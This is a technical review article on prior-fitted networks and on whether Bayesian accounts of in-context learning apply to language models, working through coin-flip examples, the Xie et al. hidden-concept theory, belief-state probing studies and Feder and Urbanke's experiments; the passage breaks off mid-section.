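# What prior-fitted networks can and cannot tell us about in-context learning in language models

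## Background: Bayesian prediction, prior-fitted networks and learning from context

A prior-fitted network is a neural network trained entirely on artificial datasets, which a program generates at random using rules written by the network's designers. Once trained, the network takes a small real dataset and a new case, and predicts the outcome for that case in a single pass, with no further training. Most are transformers, the design that also underlies large language models.

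Language models can do something that looks much the same, which researchers call in-context learning. A few worked examples in the input often improve the answer to the next case, although the model's weights do not change. The mathematical explanation for why this works in prior-fitted networks is that training pushes them towards the forecasts that Bayesian statistics would give. It is harder to say how far that explanation extends to language models, which learned from text that nobody generated for the purpose.

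### Forecasting a coin

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, called its bias. This bias is the latent task, the hidden quantity that determines how the observations are generated. In other problems, the latent task might be a function from inputs to outputs or the topic of a document. Before seeing any flips, a Bayesian predictor needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible latent tasks. For the coin, a uniform prior treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

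Suppose n flips then give k heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each bias θ by the probability of those flips under that bias, θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k), and normalizes the results to give the posterior distribution. To forecast the next flip, the predictor averages the forecasts of all the biases, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than using only the most probable bias. This average is the posterior predictive distribution.

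For the coin the average has a simple form. Under the uniform prior, any particular sequence with k heads in n flips has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. Dividing the probability of that sequence plus one more head by the probability of the sequence alone leaves

P(next flip is heads) = (k+1)/(n+2)

Laplace found this rule in the eighteenth century. It gives 1/2 before any flips, 2/3 after a single head, and 8/12 (about 0.667, not 0.7) after seven heads in ten flips. The formula uses only the counts, so the order of the flips does not matter, a property statisticians call exchangeability.

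A different prior gives a different forecast from the same flips. If a mint makes only two kinds of coin, in equal numbers, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, seven heads in ten flips make the second kind 256 times as probable as the first, and the forecast for heads is 0.798. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case. Nearly everyone continues 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, but a fourth-degree polynomial fits the four numbers perfectly and continues with 29. Both continuations are consistent with the data, so the preference for 5 must come from something else, which in Bayesian terms is the prior.

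### Scoring a forecast

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base two. A forecast of 2/3 for heads has a loss of 0.58 bits if the coin lands heads and 1.58 bits if it lands tails. The loss is infinite if the forecast gave the actual outcome probability zero. The raw frequency is therefore a bad forecast after one flip, because it gives probability zero to the side that hasn't come up.

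KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. With a uniform prior and seven heads in ten tosses, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is 0.667. Forecasting 0.7 instead increases the expected log loss by about 0.004 bits.

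These two quantities explain what training by log loss aims at. Let c be the context (the observations so far), y the next observation, p(y|c) its true conditional distribution, and q(y|c) the network's forecast. E_c is the average over contexts as they turn up in training. Then:

```
E[−log q(y|c)]
  = E_c Σ_y p(y|c) [−log q(y|c)]
  = E_c Σ_y p(y|c) [−log p(y|c)] + E_c Σ_y p(y|c) log [p(y|c)/q(y|c)]
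  = E_c [entropy of p(·|c)]      + E_c [KL(p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c))]
```

The entropy term does not depend on q, so it is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second term reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p in every context that can occur, so the best predictor is the true conditional distribution. When each training case is generated by drawing a latent task from a prior and then drawing data from that task, the true conditional is exactly the posterior predictive.

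A network can approach this target even though nobody computes it during training. If we flip several million coins eleven times each, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, about two thirds of those that give seven heads in the first ten flips will show heads on the eleventh. This happens because coins with a high bias reach seven heads more often than coins with a low one. The frequencies in the samples already match the result of Bayes' rule, so a network that learns them will predict heads with probability 8/12. Ortega and colleagues describe training samples of this kind as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

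The result describes an ideal. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) explain in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* that reaching it requires unlimited training data, a network able to represent the true conditional, and an optimiser that finds the right weights. Even then, the identity constrains the network only on the support of the training distribution, meaning the contexts to which it gives positive probability. On other contexts, the network may output anything without affecting the loss.

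On easy problems, real networks come very close to exact Bayesian prediction. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 117,000 weights on sequences of coin flips, with each sequence's bias drawn from a uniform distribution. On new sequences from the same distribution, the KL divergence between its forecasts and the exact Bayesian ones averaged about 0.00001 bits.

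### Training a prior-fitted network

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the identity into a general method for prediction from small datasets. They called the result a prior-data fitted network.

1. Draw a latent task from the prior. In one of their priors the task is itself a small random neural network: the program draws an architecture and then the weights.
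2. Draw a dataset from the task. The program picks inputs at random and passes each one through the random network to obtain its label.
3. Hide some of the labels. A random number of examples stay complete and form the context. The rest become queries, for which the network being trained sees only the input. Varying the split gives it practice on datasets of different sizes.
4. Predict the hidden labels. For each query the network outputs a whole probability distribution, which depends on the context and on that query alone. When labels are numbers, the distribution is a bar chart over fixed intervals.
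5. Score the predictions by log loss, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, discard the dataset, and start again with a new task.
6. After enough rounds, freeze the weights.
7. Feed in a real dataset as the context, with the cases of interest as queries, and read off the forecasts.

Every round uses fresh data, so the network has no fixed training set to overfit. Müller and colleagues trained each network for at most a few days on a single standard graphics processor, and the same trained network can then make predictions for any number of real datasets.

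Training a prior-fitted network requires samples from the prior, but not a formula for the probability of a dataset, which older Bayesian methods generally need. This allows much richer priors, but leaves no exact answer to check the network against. Müller and colleagues tested networks both with and without an exact answer. They began with Gaussian processes, a standard family of distributions over smooth functions. When the settings of the process are fixed, the exact posterior predictive is available, and the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then made the settings random, which removes the exact answer. Methods can still be compared using the log-loss identity. The entropy term is the same for all of them, so a difference in log loss between two methods is a difference in their KL divergence from the unknown exact answer.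 By that measure the network came closer than two standard approximations, and it ran more than 200 times faster than either. This comparison ranks the methods but doesn't show how far the best of them is from the exact answer.

Step 7 assumes that the real dataset resembles something the prior might have produced, and training cannot test this assumption. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only a bias of 0.3 or 0.6. After a few flips, the average of the two possibilities is near 0.5, so the forecast is good. With more flips, the posterior settles on 0.6, the closer of the two wrong values, and the forecast gets worse. Exact Bayesian inference behaves the same way, so the network is not the cause of the error.

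By 2026 TabPFN, the best-known family of these networks, could make predictions from tables of up to a million rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' technical report on the latest version, lists further work in time-series forecasting, causal inference, survival analysis and Bayesian optimisation. Scientists also use the networks without changing their weights. For example, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies two recent versions that were trained on data from randomly constructed causal models.

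### In-context learning in a language model

In-context learning means improving predictions from examples in the input, with the network's weights fixed. By that definition, everything a prior-fitted network does is in-context learning, but the term became popular through a language model, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gave the model as many demonstrations of a task as would fit into its input, typically 10 to 100, and then a new case to complete.

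The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a shorter example. Its prompt contains an instruction to fill in the dots, followed by "the sea" paired with "la mer", "oysters" with "huître", "the window" with "la fenêtre", and finally "cheese" with a blank. A capable model supplies "fromage", although the prompt doesn't mention French or translation. Without the three pairs, "cheese" might just as well lead to "cake" or "burger". The pairs correspond to the flips in the coin example, and "translate from English into French" is the latent task.

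That vocabulary may or may not describe what happens inside the model. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. It isn't trained to learn from examples, as a Stanford AI Lab post points out, whereas a prior-fitted network is trained to do so from the start. Both use the same log loss, so the identity holds here too: the best next-token predictor is the true conditional distribution of the training text. But the identity does not supply a latent task. The task in a prior-fitted network is a variable in the designers' program, but for text, researchers have to postulate one. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) does this by modelling each document as the product of a hidden concept.

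### Where the two cases differ

TabPFN and a language model differ in several ways, so any contrast between them cannot be credited to the prior alone. Two experiments on coins show that the architecture matters too. Feder and Urbanke's transformer, which closely matched the exact forecasts, reads its input in order, as a language model does. The original prior-fitted network is permutation-invariant, meaning that its output cannot depend on the order of the examples, because it has no information about position. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted*, trained that design on coins and then gave it contexts consisting only of heads. Under a uniform prior, the forecast probability of heads should rise from 2/3 after one head to 11/12 after ten. The network could not reproduce these forecasts because it combines its examples by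 taking weighted averages, and the average of ten identical examples is the same as the average of one. An architecture that suits exchangeable data in principle can therefore still fail on some of the simplest exchangeable data. The second version of TabPFN avoids the problem by adding random noise to its inputs.

Prior-fitted networks and language models also differ in what happens after their main training. Most prior-fitted networks are used without further training once they have been trained on synthetic data. There are some exceptions. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports better results for a variant fine-tuned on real data, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, classes an earlier variant of that kind as a hybrid. The language models that people use have usually had post-training, which consists of instruction tuning (practice in following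 written requests) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs). Neither necessarily preserves the forecasts that the model learned from text.

The table sets out the differences. In its fourth row, "reference Bayesian predictor" means an exact or numerically computed posterior predictive that researchers can compare with a network's output.

| | Prior-fitted network | Language model |
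|---|---|---|
| Who chose the prior? | The designers, by writing the program that generates the datasets | Nobody. It is implicit in the collected text, and researchers have to infer it |
| Does order carry meaning in the data? | Usually not. Given the task, the examples are independent draws | Yes, in almost all text, although the examples in a prompt may be meant as an unordered set |
| Can the architecture see order? | Typically not, across the context examples | Yes |
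| Is there an exact answer to compare with? | For simple priors, yes. For rich ones such as TabPFN's there is no practical reference Bayesian predictor | Not for natural text. Researchers can build one only for artificial tasks, and only after assuming a prior |
| What training follows? | Usually none; some variants continue on real tables | Post-training, in nearly all models in public use |

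## The argument from the engineered case to language models

The argument that language models predict in the way prior-fitted networks do has five premises.

1. Training minimises expected log loss on sequences from a fixed distribution.
2. The minimiser is that distribution's conditional, wherever the context has positive probability.
3. The distribution is a mixture over latent tasks, and the examples in the context are evidence about the task.
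4. The trained network is close to the minimiser on the prompts of interest.
5. Those prompts resemble contexts that occur in training.

If all five premises hold, the network's forecast on a prompt is approximately a posterior predictive distribution. Designers can make most of the premises true for a prior-fitted network by how they write their program, but most of them need evidence for a language model.

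### What the training objective guarantees

Premise 1 is true of a prior-fitted network by construction, because the program draws every training dataset from the same prior. Developers of language models collect text instead of sampling it, so "a fixed distribution" is an idealisation there, though a reasonable one for the main stage of training. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter point out that large models now typically go through their data only once. Each update therefore uses new text, much as if the documents were drawn from an inexhaustible source. The premise does not cover post-training, which has other objectives.

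Premise 2 restates the log-loss identity, which holds for both kinds of network. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) works it out for models that predict a sequence one token at a time. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each position, and each of these is smallest when the forecast equals the true conditional. A model that minimises the total must therefore forecast optimally at every position. In a stationary process (one whose statistics do not drift), average uncertainty about the next token cannot rise as the context gets longer. Riechers and colleagues conclude that some in-context learning, which they define as loss that falls along the context, is inevitable in any architecture that succeeds at next-token prediction.

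A model's loss can fall as it reads more context without the model inferring a task, as their own test cases show. One process they trained small transformers on produces random 0s and 1s but never two 1s in a row. The loss drops after the first symbol and then stays level, because only the latest symbol matters. Context improves the forecast, but there is no task to infer because every sequence comes from the same process. There is something to infer when the training data mix separate sources. In another of their examples, some sequences concern Harry Potter and the rest Willy Wonka, and the early tokens help the model work out which source it is reading. So the first two premises are enough for forecasts to improve with context, but premise 3 is needed for there to be a latent task.

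### A mixture over what?

Text comes with no latent task written into it, but it is always possible to invent one. Take any distribution over documents and let the latent be the whole document, d. The prior is then the probability of each document, and the forecast for the next token y after context c is

p(y | c) = Σ_d p(y | c, d) p(d | c)

The posterior p(d | c) is zero for every document d that doesn't begin with c, and the probabilities of the remaining documents are rescaled to sum to one. This gives exactly the true conditional distribution, so by this standard every distribution over documents is a mixture and every optimal predictor is Bayesian.

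Two flips of a coin with a uniformly distributed bias show how little this tells us. Head–head and tail–tail each have probability 1/3, while head–tail and tail–head each have 1/6. If the complete sequence is the latent, then after one head the remaining possibilities are head–head and head–tail, weighted two to one, so the forecast for a second head is 2/3. Laplace's rule gives the same number with the bias as the latent. The two accounts agree on every forecast, but only the second restricts which distributions are possible, since the complete sequence can serve as the latent for any distribution. With the bias as the latent, a single number must explain sequences of every length, and the flips must be independent once that number is known. This excludes many distributions, including any in which the order of the flips matters.

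Premise 3 therefore makes no definite claim until somebody names the latent variable and says how it constrains the data. For some data, a theorem partly meets this requirement. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) appeals to de Finetti's theorem, which guarantees a latent variable whenever the probability of a dataset does not depend on its order. The paper calls it "a convenient abuse of notation" to write down a latent variable when a model only approximates such a distribution. The probability of a document depends on the order of its words, so the theorem does not guarantee a latent variable for ordinary text.

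Besides a latent variable, Bayesian prediction needs a prior over its values and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data under each value. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) observe in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that a network trained directly to make forecasts balances the prior and the likelihood implicitly, and that its users can neither see nor control that balance.

### A hidden concept behind each document

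Xie and colleagues make premise 3 concrete. In their model, each document starts with a concept θ drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random at each step and produces a token. In a biography, for example, the hidden state might usually move from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next token well, a language model has to infer the document's concept from the earlier sentences.

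"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" gives an example prompt with three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns its highest probability to "Polish". Each line is ordinary text, but a biography would normally go on from a nationality to an occupation, and here the text jumps to another person's name. A prompt made by joining independent examples is thus improbable under the pretraining distribution, even when the task is familiar. Standard theorems about posteriors converging on the right answer do not apply, since they typically assume the data are independent or come from the distribution the model describes.

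Xie and colleagues' proof compares each rival concept θ with the correct one, θ*. After a prompt S_n with n examples, their relative weight is

p(θ | S_n) / p(θ* | S_n) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] · exp(n · r_n(θ))

where r_n(θ) is the logarithm of p(S_n | θ) / p(S_n | θ*), divided by n. If r_n settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. An unnatural jump between examples does no harm if it is equally improbable under both concepts, because the two probabilities cancel. It misleads only if the correct concept makes the jump less probable than the rival does. The distinguishability condition requires the evidence within each example to outweigh the most that the jumps could mislead:

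Σ_{j=1…k} KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, for every θ other than θ*

Here k is the number of tokens in an example, and KL_j measures how much the rival's prediction for the j-th token differs, on average, from the correct one. The two error terms bound the misleading evidence from how each example starts and from the delimiter between examples.

Suppose that every token supplies 0.5 nats of evidence against a rival and the error terms add up to 2 nats per example. A three-token example supplies only 1.5 nats, so the condition fails, but a five-token example supplies 2.5 nats, which leaves a margin of 0.5. Ten five-token examples then reduce the rival's relative weight by a factor of about 150.

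When the condition holds, the theorem guarantees that the most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. This guarantee covers only the top answer in the limit, so it is weaker than matching a posterior predictive. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, so they assume premise 4 in full. They also assume that the prompt's concept is one of the pretraining concepts, and that under this concept every transition between hidden states has some minimum probability. They prove that when a rival concept is too similar to satisfy the condition, the excess error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, because concepts that are hard to tell apart give similar answers.

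### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC to test whether trained networks behave like the ideal one. Its 1,000 training documents contain about 10 million tokens in total, and each document comes from one of five concepts. The test prompts contain up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. This held for both transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

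Changing the training data showed that the mixture matters. A transformer trained on a single concept gained nothing from additional examples. One trained on random transitions, which included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, also failed. A transformer with the normal training failed too when the prompts came from five new concepts.

The results for the smallest vocabulary, 50 tokens, are relevant to premise 4. The loss is for held-out documents, and the accuracy is for prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens each.

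| Network | Loss | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues point out that the two larger transformers have the same loss but different accuracy. Their accuracy intervals overlap, so this difference may be noise. The LSTM is better evidence that loss on ordinary documents was a poor guide to how close a network came to the ideal predictor on prompts. Its loss is slightly worse than that of the larger transformers, but its accuracy is far higher, although all the networks were approximating the same ideal predictor. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs benefit from their similarity to hidden Markov models.

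They also tested one prediction on GPT-3. If longer examples carry more evidence about the concept, they should help even when the test case is short. On a sentence-completion task, accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the five short examples to match the length did not help (69.6%), while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small and many other theories would predict them.

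The claim that real text has the same structure is still a hypothesis, and the Stanford AI Lab post presents it as one. Its main evidence is an experiment on 12 language models and 26 datasets, in which random labels in the examples lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing the example sentences with ones from an unrelated source, or the labels with random English words, lowered accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. A model would need correct labels to learn the task from scratch, but it can identify a familiar concept from the topic, the format and the set of possible answers.

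The same post also reports contrary evidence. GPT-3 learned almost perfectly an artificial task in which sports are labelled as animals and vegetables as sports, a mapping unlikely to have appeared in its training data. The GINC transformer could not do anything comparable. The post suggests that a concept may be a combination of several latents, including general operations such as permuting labels. That may be right, but it makes premise 3 harder to test. If researchers can redefine the concept after each surprising result, their account rules out as little as the one in which the latent is the whole document.

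### In-context learning as model averaging

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, object that hidden Markov models are too restrictive. Their own model keeps the hidden concept, z, but allows it to govern almost any process that links each input to its response. They then prove that a perfectly pretrained model forecasts by Bayesian model averaging:

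P(response | input, examples) = ∫ P(response | input, examples, z) P(z | examples) dz

The equation follows from the laws of probability, given the model and the assumption of perfect pretraining. It does not depend on the architecture, which helps to explain why LSTMs also learned in context on GINC.

A more informative result limits how much the model can lose by not knowing the concept in advance. With N equally probable concepts, its average log loss over t examples exceeds that of the best single concept by at most log(N)/t. For 1,024 concepts, the total excess is at most 10 bits, or half a bit per example over 20 examples. The bound still holds but is uninformative when the latent is empty, with every document its own concept. The best concept then predicts the document perfectly, and the permitted excess is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that document,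 which is the model's log loss on it.

The analyses by Xie and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues leave different premises unsupported. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits its training distribution perfectly, and analyse the mismatch between prompts and training text. Zhang and colleagues bound the error of an imperfectly trained transformer and show that the bound shrinks with more layers and more training data. In their main analysis, however, prompts have no delimiters and come from the same data-generating model as the training sequences, so the jumps between examples that Xie and colleagues worked to control do not arise.

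### Why average loss is not enough

Premises 4 and 5 are linked because training controls only the average error. Suppose the KL divergence between a network's forecasts and the true conditionals averages ε over training contexts, and the prompts of interest make up a fraction δ of those contexts. The divergence on these prompts can then average as much as ε/δ. If ε is 0.001 bits and δ is one in a million, this bound is 1,000 bits, which is too loose to be useful. Real networks usually do much better because what they learn from common contexts carries over to rare ones, but the training objective does not guarantee this transfer.

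A prior-fitted network trains only on datasets paired with a query, which is the kind of input that users will supply, although a real dataset may still be unlike any from the prior. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter found that, even for datasets the prior allows, forecasts moved away from the exact ones as the data became less probable. For a language model, δ is unknown. Xie and colleagues' analysis suggests that it is small for prompts that string unrelated examples together. Riechers and colleagues exclude such cases by restricting their results to contexts from the training distribution.

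Feder and Urbanke make the general point that "Bayesian behavior cannot be inferred from good average loss alone." In their experiments, they therefore change the source of the sequences in controlled ways and check whether the network's forecasts respond as the exact Bayesian forecasts do. Such a test needs a reference Bayesian predictor, which doesn't exist for natural text.

### Three claims called "Bayesian"

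Researchers who call a network Bayesian may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

**The outputs match the posterior predictive of a named prior.** Prior-fitted networks satisfy this claim, which researchers can test by comparing forecasts with those of a reference predictor. Agarwal (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, makes this comparison on artificial tasks with a known posterior and too many possible sequences to memorise. Small transformers came within about 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact answer, while simpler networks of similar capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. Such agreement concerns only inputs and outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network approximates the function from contexts to forecasts that Bayes' rule would define, rather than running Bayes' rule over a written-down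 prior.

**The outputs are coherent under some prior.** This claim does not specify the prior, and without further restrictions it is as empty as premise 3, because any model that assigns probabilities to whole sequences is coherent under the prior in which each sequence is its own latent. The claim has content if the prior must treat the examples as exchangeable. Forecasts then cannot depend on the order of the examples, and *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) shows that the one-step forecasts converge to a limit, which can serve as the latent. A researcher can test this restricted claim from the outputs alone, with no reference predictor. On GINC, reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which is evidence against coherence under an exchangeable prior. This result alone is not evidence against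 the prior in Xie and colleagues' theory, because token order matters in a hidden Markov model.

**The network internally represents a posterior.** Researchers test this claim by examining activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer, because outputs cannot settle it. For data from a known hidden Markov model, they calculate the belief state, which is the posterior distribution over the current hidden state, and check whether a linear formula can recover it from the activations. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that this works in small transformers trained on such data, including a case where the possible belief states form a fractal.

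In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the method to six openly available language models. They generated strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed themselves, so the strings are unlikely to resemble anything in the training text. At the best layer, the linear formula accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief state. When they replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one, the model's output moved towards the forecast the new one implied, but random belief states did not have this effect.

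This is the best evidence so far that ordinary language models track a posterior, but it is a posterior over a process's current hidden state, not over tasks. Balcells and colleagues distinguish inferring that state from inferring which process generated the string, and in-context learning from a few examples depends on the latter. They measured only the former, and only after 15,000 letters, when the model's forecasts had stopped improving and it had presumably already inferred which process generated the string. Their results also show that a model's outputs can be less accurate than its internal information would allow. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically forecast only about as accurately as a predictor that looks at the last three to five letters, although in most cases its activations held enough information to do better.

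*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies something closer to a latent task, in which models infer the mean and spread of a distribution from data in the prompt. It finds that their activations lie on smooth, curved surfaces that correspond to different inferred values. A network that represented only its best estimates of the mean and spread might show a similar pattern, so the surfaces alone don't show that the models represent a full posterior.

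Text that looks natural gives weaker results. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while a hidden variable, with eight values arranged in a ring, nudged the model's activations. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the prose. The linear formula recovered about half of the variation in the exact posterior (R² of 0.49) and identified the variable's current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. A second transformer, trained on prose in which the variable jumped between values at random instead of following the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents. The first network therefore mostly tracked which value the recent words suggested, and knowledge of how the variable moves added only a little.

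A system can also represent a posterior without using it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) proves this with a minimal example in which two systems have to learn a hidden bit θ and then classify inputs by a rule that depends on it. Both systems update their probability for θ identically at every step and report it correctly when asked, but only one uses it to classify. That system makes no errors, while the other fails whenever θ is 1. A researcher who examined only the posteriors could not tell which system would succeed.

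### The case for generalising, and a reply

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter make the most direct case for extending the Bayesian view beyond networks with a designed prior. They argue that when data are plentiful and each example appears once, it is more useful to see the network as approximating the posterior defined by the process that generated the data. The traditional view, that training looks for the weights that best fit a particular dataset, made sense when training made many passes over small datasets. For language, they suggest that a latent might be a particular person who begins a document with a particular intention. They expect an architecture's biases to matter less as networks grow, provided that the network can represent the posterior.

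They see this as relevant to the dispute over whether language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that merely recombine patterns from their training text. A posterior averages over many latents, and the average can have a form that none of the latents has. In their experiments, small prior-fitted networks produced kinds of curves that were absent from training, and the exact posterior predicted many of them. If language models work the same way, some of their apparently novel behaviour is what Bayesian averaging over training tasks would produce.

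Müller, Hollmann and Hutter's argument is strong for the first two premises, which need only the log loss and a steady supply of new data. For premise 3, they give an example of a latent variable but don't specify a prior over authors and intentions or a likelihood for the text those authors write. Their experiments cannot support premises 4 and 5 for language models, because they use different kinds of networks and data. The researchers recognise this and list the behaviour of language models among the questions for future work.

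Wu makes the corresponding point about Xie and colleagues, whose result "is not a theorem that arbitrary natural-language prompts implement Bayesian inference". It applies to an ideal predictor, a specified mixture and prompts that satisfy the distinguishability condition. Wu accepts that controlled experiments show trained sequence models can approximate Bayesian prediction. This rules out the objection that transformers cannot do this, and makes it a reasonable hypothesis that language models do. To test the hypothesis on a real prompt, a researcher must specify the latent, the prior and the likelihood before looking at the model's answers, because otherwise some choice of the three will fit whatever the model does.

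## What can be predicted when the prior is known

Researchers who generate the training data themselves can specify all three in advance. They can then use the exact Bayesian forecasts to predict how a trained network will respond to data unlike its training data, including how large its errors will be. The accuracy of these predictions sets a standard for similar claims about language models.

### Sequences with a shared structure

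Feder and Urbanke ran the most detailed test of this kind. Each training sequence came from a source with newly drawn parameters, so a network could learn only what the sequences had in common, which were the family of sources and the prior over its parameters.

Their reference Bayesian predictor, which they call informed Bayes, has the family and the prior but not the parameters of the current sequence. If P_θ is the source with parameters θ and π is the prior, the predictor gives a sequence the probability

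Q(x₁…x_n) = ∫ P_θ(x₁…x_n) π(θ) dθ

The reference predictor forecasts the next token by dividing the probability of the sequence with that token added by the probability of the sequence without it, as in the derivation of Laplace's rule. Feder and Urbanke score predictors by regret, the expected extra log loss compared with a predictor that knows θ. Even the reference predictor has some regret, because it has to infer θ from the tokens.

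Apart from coins, all the sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. Each token has its own row of these probabilities. A number called the depth controls how uneven the rows are, with greater depths concentrating the probability on fewer tokens.

| Source | What all sequences share | What changes with each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | The prior on the bias | The bias |
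| Product, known encoding | A table that assigns each of 64 tokens a pair of coordinates, which follow independent chains | The depths and transition probabilities of the two chains |
| Product, hidden encoding | The fact that 16 tokens stand for such pairs | The table itself and the transition probabilities |
| Uniform base | 64 tokens, none of them favoured overall | The depth and the rows |
| Shared base | The rule that all 64 rows are reshaped versions of one set of token frequencies | The frequencies, the depth and the rows |
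| Pooled | An equal mixture of the three 64-token families | The family and its parameters |

The coin experiment measures how much a prior that matches the test data reduces loss. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network with the two-point prior was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors is 2.290 bits, and both differences have a standard error of 0.015. The effect is small, since even a predictor that knows the bias loses about 185 bits on such a sequence, but the networks reproduced it to within sampling error.

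### Hidden structure needs larger networks

Two layers were enough to come close to the reference predictor when the tokens showed the structure directly, as with coins and the product source with a known encoding. With a hidden encoding, the network has to infer for each sequence which tokens share a coordinate. The reference predictor does this by summing over all 259,459,200 distinct tables. The table below gives the regret after 1,024 tokens for networks each trained on 25.6 million sequences.

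| Predictor | Regret in bits (two training runs) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers | 0.128 and 0.120 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 0.107 and 0.056 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Reference Bayesian predictor | 0.038 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |

The two-layer networks do about as well as a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 tokens as unrelated. Their effective prior may therefore be cruder than the training prior, although similar losses don't prove that the forecasts are the same. When Feder and Urbanke quadrupled the training data for one two-layer network, its gap to the reference fell only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits.

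The shared-base source also needed eight layers and 25.6 million sequences. After 64 tokens, two-layer networks trained on 6.4 million sequences were up to 0.22 bits behind the reference, while the eight-layer networks were less than 0.007 bits behind. The learning-rate schedule also differed, so this comparison does not show how much size, amount of training and schedule each contributed.

Even the best networks were less accurate partway through a sequence. With the hidden encoding, the eight-layer gap was more than 0.02 bits after 256 tokens but only about 0.002 after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the sum over tables is hardest to imitate when the evidence has ruled out some tables but more than one is still plausible.

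### Four tests on unfamiliar data and special cases

Feder and Urbanke then fixed the networks' weights and ran four further tests.

**Relabelled tokens.** Networks trained on the known encoding received sequences in which a random permutation had scrambled the 64 labels. The reference predictor still reads each label as the old pair (U, V), so it can only fit two separate chains to data that no longer separate that way. Its regret approaches

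R = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where H is entropy (average uncertainty in bits) and U′ and V′ are the next coordinates. The first two terms give the uncertainty that remains when each coordinate's forecast uses only its own current value. The last term gives the smaller uncertainty that remains when the forecast uses both together. At depth four the formula gives 2.237 bits, a loss that no amount of further context would remove. After 1,024 tokens, the longest sequence the networks could read, the reference had reached 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer 2.309. They agreed less well early on, with a gap of 0.209 bits after 32 tokens, which four-layer networks reduced to about 0.062.

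After 256 tokens, one or both coordinates switched to new transition probabilities without any signal. The reference predictor assumes that these probabilities never change, so it keeps averaging in the outdated evidence. KL divergence adds across independent coordinates, so two changes should raise regret exactly twice as much as one. One change raised the transformer's regret at the end of the sequence by 0.1725 bits. Two changes should therefore have raised it by 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350. Any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and alike would show this doubling, so total regret is a more specific test of Bayesian prediction. After two changes, total regret was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the reference predictor.

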